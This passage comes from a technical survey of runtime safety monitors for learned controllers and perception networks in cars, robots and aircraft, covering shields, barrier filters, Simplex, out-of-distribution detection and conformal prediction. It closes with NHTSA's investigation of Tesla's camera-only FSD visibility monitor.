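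In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model of the world. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out details that do not affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

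A car can obey every speed and distance limit and still enter a closed area or run out of fuel. To prevent this, a monitor has to check commands against the mission's requirements as well as these limits.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) presents a Simplex-type system for enforcing mission rules written in temporal logic. The system can enforce a required order of tasks, because a machine that breaks this rule does so at a definite moment. A rule such as "the car must eventually reach the depot" is unenforceable, because a car that has not arrived might still do so later. Adding a deadline or a fuel limit turns this into a rule that a monitor can check.

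*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) applies this approach to high-level driving commands. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks whether the car would avoid collisions and restricted areas and still be able to visit its checkpoints and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. If any predicted step fails a check, the monitor blocks the command instead of adjusting it, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

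They injected faults into the mission planner of a simulated car, so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted fuel. Each method faced the same 108 runs, with three checkpoint layouts and varying traffic:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Faults detected | Runs entering a restricted area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
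| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The result in the second row was inevitable, since a monitor with no information about checkpoints cannot detect a missed one. In the last two rows, both monitors had the mission rules, but only the one that looked ahead improved the outcome. Looking one step ahead raised success to 52 per cent, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72 per cent, with little gain beyond that. At four steps, the monitor wrongly rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands in runs without faults.

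In a smaller trial, a neural network issued the commands. Over 36 runs, the mission monitor raised the network's success rate from 28 to 75 per cent. With a monitor that checked only driving safety, the rate was 25 per cent.

More than a quarter of the missions in the main trial still failed with the new monitor. The fallback had activated in every failed run, and in four-fifths of them the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Slowing down in lane is a weak response to a missed checkpoint or dense traffic, so Tsai and Hariri propose adding a planner that can find a new route.

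### Oscillation and conflicting limits

Smooth corrections are a main attraction of filters, but a filter can still oscillate in practice. When Singletary and colleagues tuned a standard barrier filter to let a simulated pendulum approach its limit quickly, the command oscillated near that limit. Their blended filter avoided the oscillation, but it also restricts fast movement along a boundary. This restriction matters more when a drone has to pass close to an obstacle than when it has to stay inside a box.

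A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filtered machines can come to rest in the wrong place or circle indefinitely. For example, if a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the controller keeps commanding the robot forward and the filter keeps cancelling the command, so the robot stops in front of the pillar. The filter checks only the next command, so a planner has to find a way around.

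A more serious problem arises when no command satisfies every limit. Suppose the designer of the car in the worked case had defined h as the gap minus the distance travelled in 1.8 seconds, a common rule for following distance that Ames and colleagues also used. At a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, h is 3, which still counts as safe. But the filter would require braking of (15 − 3)/1.8 = 6.7 metres per second squared, and the brakes can deliver only 6, so the optimisation has no solution.

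Ames and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The car kept its following distance, but it braked and accelerated harder than was comfortable. They fixed this by building the braking limit into h, as the stopping-distance version does. They also made the driver's chosen speed a soft goal, which the filter may miss, and kept the safe distance as a hard limit.

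Finding a safe command is harder with several dangers at once. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined collision avoidance and geofencing successfully in simulation but left the limits of the aircraft's controls to future work. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derived tests that show in advance where a safe command exists, though only for machines with linear equations of motion. Other designs need a fallback for when the filter finds no safe command. For shields in that position, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement where possible, which a designer should decide before the machine is in service.

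### Caution and faulty measurements

A filter is as conservative as the safe set it uses. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) reports on a shield for robots moving among pedestrians. The shield predicts where people will walk and adds a margin based on how wrong recent predictions have been. It was safer than the alternatives and kept the robot farther from people. Journeys took about as long as with the alternatives in two of the recorded crowds, but longer in a third, where pedestrians were densely packed.

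Designers can limit how much filters and shields intervene. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter with a single setting for how strongly it intervenes, much like α. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which block an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold. Such a shield must also add up risks over time. If each risky action carries a 10 per cent chance of a crash, a shield that checks each action separately can approve several in a row and raise the risk for the whole trip far above a 10 per cent limit.

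No setting of α protects against a wrong measurement. If the car's distance sensor reads 3 metres too long, the filter keeps its computed value of h positive, but the car can still hit the obstacle at up to 6 metres per second (22 kilometres per hour). Subtracting the largest expected error from h prevents this but makes the filter more cautious. For uncertain positions, Feng describes a shield that keeps a set of possible states and rules out actions that could take any of them outside the safe region. Both methods need a reliable bound on the error, which is difficult to obtain when a neural network produces the measurement.

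### Controllers that lean on the filter

A controller that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid the actions the filter prevents. Alshiekh and colleagues accepted this limitation, writing that if the learning software receives the reward for the corrected action, it "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and the shield must stay on permanently.

In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 metres square with one obstacle, using 5 million training steps and ten random seeds. The robot learned to reach the goal with a safety filter correcting its commands, but drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was turned off. A real four-wheeled robot running one of the trained controllers did the same. The network had assigned high value to positions inside the obstacle because the filter had always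 steered the robot safely past.

When the robot was penalised for departing from the filter's advice but not forced to follow it, it learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. When the filter was instead faded out during training, the robot eventually reached the goal without it and seldom came close enough to the obstacle to have triggered the filter.

*CBF-RL* (2025) trained a controller for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, using a safety filter and rewards for safer behaviour. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This is good evidence that a controller can learn safety rules, but removing the filter also removes the mathematical guarantee of safety.

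Others see no need to remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller that trains and operates behind the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained to obey the safety limits itself. The proof assumes that the filter prevents every violation and blocks only the commands it must, which few real filters do. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained this way learned tactics that avoided needless corrections. However, that filter relies on a learned estimate of safety, so it needs separate evidence before anyone can treat it as the verified part of the system.

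A controller can safely rely on the filter as long as the filter works. The danger is a common-cause failure, such as the loss of a distance sensor that both the filter and the controller use, or a software update that disables the filter unnoticed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a middle course, in which training penalises the controller for the size of each correction so that it learns to propose safe actions itself. Keeping the filter on after training preserves the safety guarantee.

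Operators should also record how often and how strongly the filter intervenes. If a delivery robot's filter normally corrects one command in a thousand and starts correcting one in ten, something has changed in the controller, the sensors or the street. The robot should slow down until someone finds the cause, even if it has not broken any safety limit.

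## Monitors that watch the learned model, 2017 to 2026

Filters, shields and Simplex switches act on an estimate of the machine's state and surroundings. If a perception network leaves a pedestrian out of that estimate, they cannot react to that person. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its network misses a person standing 25 metres ahead, so the road appears clear for 80 metres. The Simplex monitor lets the car continue because 80 metres exceeds its switching distance of 24.75 metres, and the car's speed, braking and steering all look normal until it hits the person.

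Researchers have built monitors that look for signs of error in perception. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors by what they check. Some check that the machine is operating in the conditions its designers intended, some that the input resembles the training data, and others that the model's internal signals and outputs look normal. Designers can also compare the model's output with readings from a separate sensor.

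### Confidence scores and calibration

A perception network usually gives each object it detects a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest monitor rejects detections that score below a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2017.

A threshold is easier to choose if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the detections it scores at 0.8 should be correct. If only 60 per cent are, the model is overconfident. Engineers check calibration by grouping predictions on labelled images by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that are correct. They can then rescale the scores to match those shares.

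A model that gives every detection a score of 0.85 and is right 85 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate good detections from bad ones. A model calibrated on labelled images from clear days may also lose its calibration in fog. The most important limit of calibration is that an object the network misses entirely has no score.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a network that detects objects in laser-scanner data on 6,019 recorded frames of city driving. In 918 frames, the network missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. A monitor that raised an alarm when the highest confidence score in a frame was low flagged 98 per cent of those frames, but also 99 per cent of the others. It ranked frames slightly worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and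 also more chances of one high score. This was a crude use of confidence, since the score for the most obvious car is a poor guide to whether the network has missed a hidden cyclist.

Their own monitor, TRIM, uses the network's internal signals instead. It summarises the activity in the early layers with a few statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and passes the summaries from four successive frames to a small second network. It ranks a frame with a missed object as more suspicious than a frame without one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a version that uses only one frame.

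TRIM had to flag 76 per cent of the good frames to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a missed object. The single-frame version had to flag 82 per cent. To catch 80 per cent of the frames with a missed object, TRIM still had to flag half of the good frames, or about 3,000 false alarms an hour at the two frames a second in this data. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as one signal among several. The second network needs only 0.16 milliseconds per decision, so computing time is not an obstacle.

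### Discarding doubtful actions

Confidence scores are more useful where the machine can choose another action. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that an AI system from DeepMind and Google was controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. A 2016 version had only made recommendations to the operators. According to ITOps Times, the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.

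The system had eight safety mechanisms. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked the best remaining action against safety constraints set by the operators, who could leave AI control at any time. The constraints and the operators' override mattered because they still worked if the model was confident but wrong. The slow pace also helped, because a data centre, unlike a car approaching a pedestrian, can usually keep its present settings for a few minutes while software or a person looks for a better action.

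Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, used doubt about a learned controller to switch to a safe one earlier. They simulated traffic lights at four junctions, with a learned controller, a simple timer as the safe controller and a monitor that switched when average traffic speed fell below 4 metres per second. A second monitor predicted whether the speed would soon fall that far. For five minutes, they sent in an unusual pattern of traffic:

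| Controller | Average speed in unusual traffic | Average speed over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.90 m/s | 5.65 m/s |
| Learned controller only | 3.42 m/s | 5.53 m/s |
| Learned controller with speed monitor | 4.66 m/s | 5.76 m/s |
| Learned controller with both monitors | 5.06 m/s | 5.94 m/s |

Every ten seconds, the second monitor simulated the next 100 seconds of traffic. This simulation took the place of a confidence score, and is probably better evidence than one produced by the network itself. Wheatman and colleagues warn that a certainty monitor is not sufficient alone, because it can also be wrong about the situation. They limit the design to systems in which no single decision can cause total failure, which they say probably excludes self-driving cars.

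### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and running all of them on each image. If four networks place a pedestrian 18 to 20 metres away and a fifth gives 35, the spread is a warning, and the car can slow down or plan for the shortest distance. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which it runs several times with a different random part switched off each time.

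Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence of a correct output than disagreement is of an error, because the networks can all fail for the same reason, as duplicate sensors can. If the training images never showed a person pushing a bicycle across a road, all five networks may miss a person doing so. Different training data or different sensors make shared errors less likely.

### Out-of-distribution detection

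An out-of-distribution monitor runs before or alongside the model and compares each input with the training data. Some of these monitors check little more than image quality, which Tesla's camera degradation detection also checks. Dario and colleagues built one of this kind for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training set.

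They compared it with two other monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range for landing. The other recorded the range of internal signals when the network was right in training and raised an alarm when new signals fell outside it. The network was wrong on 20 per cent of the images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. Converted into shares of wrong and correct images, the results were:

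| Monitor | All images rejected | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% | 39% |

The image-property monitor was hardly better than chance, because rejecting 19 per cent of images at random would also catch about 19 per cent of the errors. The internal-signal monitor was about twice as good as chance. The network was still wrong on 18 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted. The position monitor should be judged somewhat more leniently, because it is meant to reject landings outside the intended range whether or not the network handles them correctly.

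The image-property monitor did better on damaged images, though unevenly. With slight random noise, it caught every error but rejected almost every image. With moderate frosted blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors.

Cai and Koutsoukos at Vanderbilt University describe a more elaborate monitor in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). One version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction is worse for unfamiliar scenes, so the size of the error indicates how strange the image is. The monitor compares this error with those from 2,040 ordinary images that the autoencoder did not train on. If 20 of them had an error at least as large, the new image gets a p-value of 20/2,040, or about 0.01.

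One small p-value means little, since about one ordinary image in a hundred would score 0.01 or less. The monitor therefore generates several reconstructions of each image and combines their p-values into a number M, which grows when many of them are small. It then keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − c)

The constant c pulls the total, S, back towards zero during normal driving, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. A faster version replaces the autoencoder with a network that measures how far an image lies from the centre of the training data, and combines p-values from the last few frames.

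They tested both versions in a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour had to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, using a network that estimated the distance from camera images. The network had been trained only in light rain. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in training, and in one example the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitors detected the change in all 92 runs and raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108, depending on their settings. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, in which a car at 95 kilometres per hour travels 16 to 28 metres.

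These are good results for 2020, but they cover little driving. If each of the 108 ordinary runs lasted about seven seconds, as one example did, they total under 13 minutes. A monitor that averages more than ten false alarms an hour could still raise none in that time. Photographs were also harder than simulated rain. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a related monitor that was trained on Boeing's airport images of aircraft and ground vehicles and had to recognise people as unfamiliar. It ranked an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one about 85 per cent of the time.

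### Conformal prediction

The Vanderbilt monitor ranks how strange an input is. Conformal prediction applies the same idea to a model's errors and produces a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. For a network that estimates distance, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on n labelled examples that it did not train on, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the share of misses the designer accepts.
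3. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

With 99 examples and δ = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 metres, a prediction of 20 metres becomes a range of 18.6 to 21.4 metres, and a cautious monitor uses 18.6. The coverage guarantee is

P(true distance lies in the range) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are inside the range. It doesn't depend on the quality of the network, though a poor network gets a wide range.

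The reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new examples could just as well have come in any order. Successive video frames break this assumption because each resembles the last. Fog also breaks it if the old examples came from clear days. The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If one trip in ten is at night, coverage of 95 per cent by day and 45 per cent by night still averages 90 per cent.

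Conformal prediction can supply the error bound that safety filters need, but 90 per cent coverage is far too low for emergency braking. Reducing misses to one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 labelled examples, because with fewer the method cannot give a finite bound.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability. It adjusts the working value of δ after each step:

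δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss widens the following ranges, and a series of hits slowly narrows them. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches δ however the conditions change.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used this method to predict whether a simulated car would come too close to an obstacle in the next five steps. In one test, a small car drove round a corridor 1.5 metres wide with five of its 21 laser beams missing. In the other, a race car shared the track with up to five other vehicles, although its controller had trained with only one. The table gives the share of violations that each method predicted and the share of its alarms that were correct:

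| Method | Missing beams: violations predicted | Missing beams: alarms correct | Traffic: violations predicted | Traffic: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a range | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Conformal | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With retraining, warnings came an average of at least 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible five. Most of the gain in the corridor came from retraining the path predictor on its own large errors, since adaptation without this retraining caught no more than the ordinary method. In traffic, about four in ten alarms were still false.

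The long-run guarantee is weak over a short trip. With this study's settings, the formula allows misses in a fraction of up to 0.1 + 21/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a corridor run of 200 steps, that is about 20 per cent, and the misses could all come at the same corner. The monitor must also receive the correct answer soon after each prediction. Lin and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so their results do not cover cases where the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian.

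### Rules for objects that flicker or vanish

If a network detects a pedestrian in five frames, loses the person for two and then detects them again, it was probably wrong in the two frames between. Temporal logic can express the rule that this breaks:

always (object near → for the next second, object detected or out of view)

A monitor can check such a rule without knowing why the network failed. In the Tempe crash, a rule that allowed one change of class every two seconds would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact. Flicker rules need exceptions because people can disappear from view behind parked vans. They also cannot help when the network never detects an object.

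Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used temporal rules to choose between networks in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022). They combined two tools. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) runs simulations to map where a learned component works well, choosing each new run where the result should be most informative. R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit) checks temporal rules while the system operates.

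*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) extended this to an uncrewed aircraft that follows a runway's centre line with a wing-mounted camera. SYSAI tests in a flight simulator showed that one network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while a second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. R2U2 could therefore switch to the second network when dirt appeared in those places, or to a verified fallback if neither network was adequate.

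One of He and Schumann's rules for changing networks requires the image to have been blurred for the previous ten seconds and the new network to have been inactive for the previous 20. These conditions prevent rapid switching. A ten-second delay is acceptable when both networks still work, but a car at 15 metres per second would travel 150 metres in that time. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the work demonstrates a design but not its reliability.

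Checking rules no longer requires much computing. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, in the boot of an autonomous car. During two hours on public roads, it checked 60 rules while sensor data arrived 85 times a second.

Rules are harder to write for a learned model because it may represent a scene as thousands of numbers, none of which stands for "the gripper is holding an object". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes building rules directly from such representations, for example to require that a gripper not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. This allows more kinds of rules, but the monitor then depends on a learned representation that may be wrong.

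### Comparison with an independent sensor

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to obstacle detection. It adds a conventional, verified program that groups laser-scanner points into obstacles without identifying them. If this program finds an obstacle in the car's path that the learned network missed, the car brakes to a stop.

The guarantee comes from geometry. Laser beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle must be taller to be certain of detection farther away. The program always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

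y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres. An obstacle one metre tall is then certain to be detected within 35 metres. With the brakes and delays of the earlier example car, the highest safe speed is about 18 metres per second (66 kilometres per hour). For an obstacle half a metre tall, the distance falls to 10 metres and the speed to about 9 metres per second.

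This design stops the car for harmless obstacles, such as a parked car in the next lane. To avoid such stops, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. The verified layer can use the learned network's lane markings to check whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. If the obstacle is in an adjacent lane, the car only releases the throttle. The verified layer can also send the learned planner the position of an obstacle that the learned network missed, so that the planner can find a way around it before the car has to stop.

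Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it may use such an output if the output neither feeds into nor depends on obstacle detection. Lane detection meets this requirement, but an earlier processing step that supplies the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could mislead both layers.

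They made a driving network miss a stationary obstacle in a simulator, with ten runs for each design and position:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | Collided in all 10 runs | Completed all 10, in 10.5 seconds on average |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in all 10 | Completed 1, in 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | Stopped safely in all 10 | Completed 7, in 15.1 seconds on average |

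In a separate simulator, passing information about the missed obstacle to the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 runs. The network in the main test could not take this information as input, so nobody has yet tested both directions together.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also assumes that no sensor fails. The driving network and the verified program both use the laser scanner, so the design protects against errors in the network but not against a scanner failure.

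The lane information adds another risk. A single driving network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same images and scans, so glare could spoil both outputs at once, even if the system diagram shows them as independent. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the verified layer half the time. If both errors occur, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give an accident risk of 10 per cent for Perception Simplex, 51 per cent for Synergistic Simplex and 91 per cent for the network alone. They describe the added risk as marginal, which is true only if lane errors seldom mislead the verified layer. A cautious designer could ignore the lane information whenever the camera image is poor.

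### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, there will be 3.6 false alarms an hour. To reduce that to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor could give a false alarm on only one check in 36 million.

A common remedy for false alarms is to act only after three alarms in a row. Waiting for two more checks takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a trillion, and a false intervention would occur about once in 3,200 years of driving.

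False alarms are not independent, because the glare or odd-looking signboard that caused one is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 3.6 false alarms an hour come in bursts of ten on average, or 0.36 bursts an hour. About 81 per cent of the bursts last for at least three checks, so the rule filters out only about a fifth of them, and the car still makes 0.29 false interventions an hour, or one every three and a half hours.

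Requiring three alarms in a row can also delay real detections. If a monitor has a 90 per cent chance of flagging each bad frame, independently of the others, it will flag all three frames in a given run of three bad ones only 73 per cent of the time. A graded response avoids this delay, because the car starts to slow at the first alarm.

Another approach limits the chance of any false alarm during a whole run, however many checks the run contains. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned safety function similar to the h of a safety filter. In simulations where the function was valid, one version of the monitor raised false alarms in at most 3.5 per cent of runs from any starting state, and another in at most 11.4 per cent. A rate per run is more useful to an operator than a rate per check, but at 3.5 per cent, a fleet making 1,000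 trips a day would still have 35 false alarms a day. Failure detectors for robot policies also involve a trade-off between false alarms and detection time, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) scores them on both.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The main criticism of out-of-distribution detection is that it detects unusual inputs rather than the model's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a model may handle an unusual input correctly and fail on an ordinary one. In their experiments, monitors that were very good at finding unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety, and testing monitors on that ability did not identify the one that was best at finding errors.

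In a second Vanderbilt experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos monitored a simulated car on roads with painted lines designed to mislead its driving network. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues changed the mass of a pole balanced on a cart, the movements became very unlike those in training, but the controller usually kept the pole upright.

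Guérin and colleagues propose instead to judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it rejects. Dario and colleagues used this test, as did TRIM. It is the better test, and the results are discouraging. But it requires labelled errors, which are scarce for a good model and may not include the next kind of failure.

Defenders of out-of-distribution detection can argue that an unusual input is a reason for caution even when the model's output is right, because the developers' test results no longer apply. This argument is persuasive when the cautious response causes little disruption, such as a delivery robot slowing down in unusual light. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on sensor data, delays and the model's outputs.

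Monitors may also share the model's blind spots. TRIM reads the detector's own internal signals, so a pedestrian who leaves no trace in them is invisible to both. A separate monitor trained on the same images may classify the same scenes as normal. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors for driving models on cases that included 15 unsafe plans chosen as a challenge. One version of SelfOracle, a monitor based on autoencoders, flagged one of the 15, and another version flagged two. Written rules avoid the blind spots that come from training data, but a rule-based monitor flagged only four, as did a monitor that checked the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

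Comparing the model's output with an independent sensor is the strongest reply to this objection, because a laser scanner can detect an obstacle that appeared in no training image. This check catches only some errors, however, because a scanner cannot detect whether a traffic light is red.

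## Camera-only driver assistance and the driver as fallback, 2021 to 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver is the fallback and must watch the road, ready to take over when necessary. The industry calls this Level 2 automation. FSD detects the road ahead with cameras alone, and a monitor should warn the driver when the cameras no longer work well enough. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether the warning comes in time.

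### The change to cameras alone

Until 2021, Teslas combined cameras with a forward-facing radar, which measures distance and speed from radio echoes. In May 2021, Tesla began delivering North American Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar. It temporarily limited automatic steering in those cars to 75 miles per hour and set a longer following distance while the new software was unproven.

Low sun, fog and dust can blind a camera. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla therefore developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is a runtime monitor that checks whether poor visibility is impairing the cameras.

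Tesla has not published how the monitor works, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, refers to two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA requests the size of each version's training set, its threshold, and its counts of misses and false alarms. The monitor is therefore probably a learned classifier that uses the same cameras as the driving software. It may detect a washed-out image, but it has no independent data on what is behind the glare.

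### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened the case, PE24031, with four crashes. By March 2026 the case covered nine, in which one person died and one was injured. In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck a pedestrian, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the alert was missing or late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

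Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, Engineering Analysis EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. In its opening summary, NHTSA extends its concerns to the updated monitor, adds six recent incidents for analysis, and warns that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office has raised the related problem that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's data link.

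These findings are strong evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions, but they do not show how often it does, because a collection of crashes leaves out every trip on which an alert worked. It is also hard to estimate risk from nine crashes without the number of miles driven, which the regulator has now requested for each month and driving mode.

An Engineering Analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). The case was still open in August 2026. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The public may not see the answers, since Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response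 to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version of it exists.

### The dispute over radar

Tesla's main argument for cameras alone is that a second type of sensor creates conflicts. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote in April 2021, adding that vision was more precise. In a post that Jalopnik quotes, Musk also argued that radar made the combined signal noisier and that people drive with their eyes. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave examples of problems with radar at a conference that June. In one, the radar repeatedly lost and regained track of a car that was braking hard. In another, it contributed to needless slowing near a bridge.

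On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" method, which uses the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. According to NHTSA, Tesla said this eliminates the degradation from glare. The method could recover detail that ordinary processing discards, but not light that thick fog or dust has blocked.

The argument for a second sensor type is that it reduces the risk of common-cause failure. Eight cameras facing into the same dust cloud can all fail together, whereas radar works in glare and copes much better with fog and dust. Radar also directly measures the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead, which is the information FSD lacked in the additional crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla removed radar against its engineers' advice.

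One document Tesla gave investigators is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has requested the related emails, test records and safety assessments. Its contents are not public, and the title does not show whether it describes a general finding or a few cases in which radar helped.

Radar would not have prevented every crash. Older automotive radars had coarse resolution, and their software often ignored stationary objects because road signs and bridges produced so many echoes. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, and most of those crashes happened before Tesla dropped radar. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had working cameras, radar and lidar.

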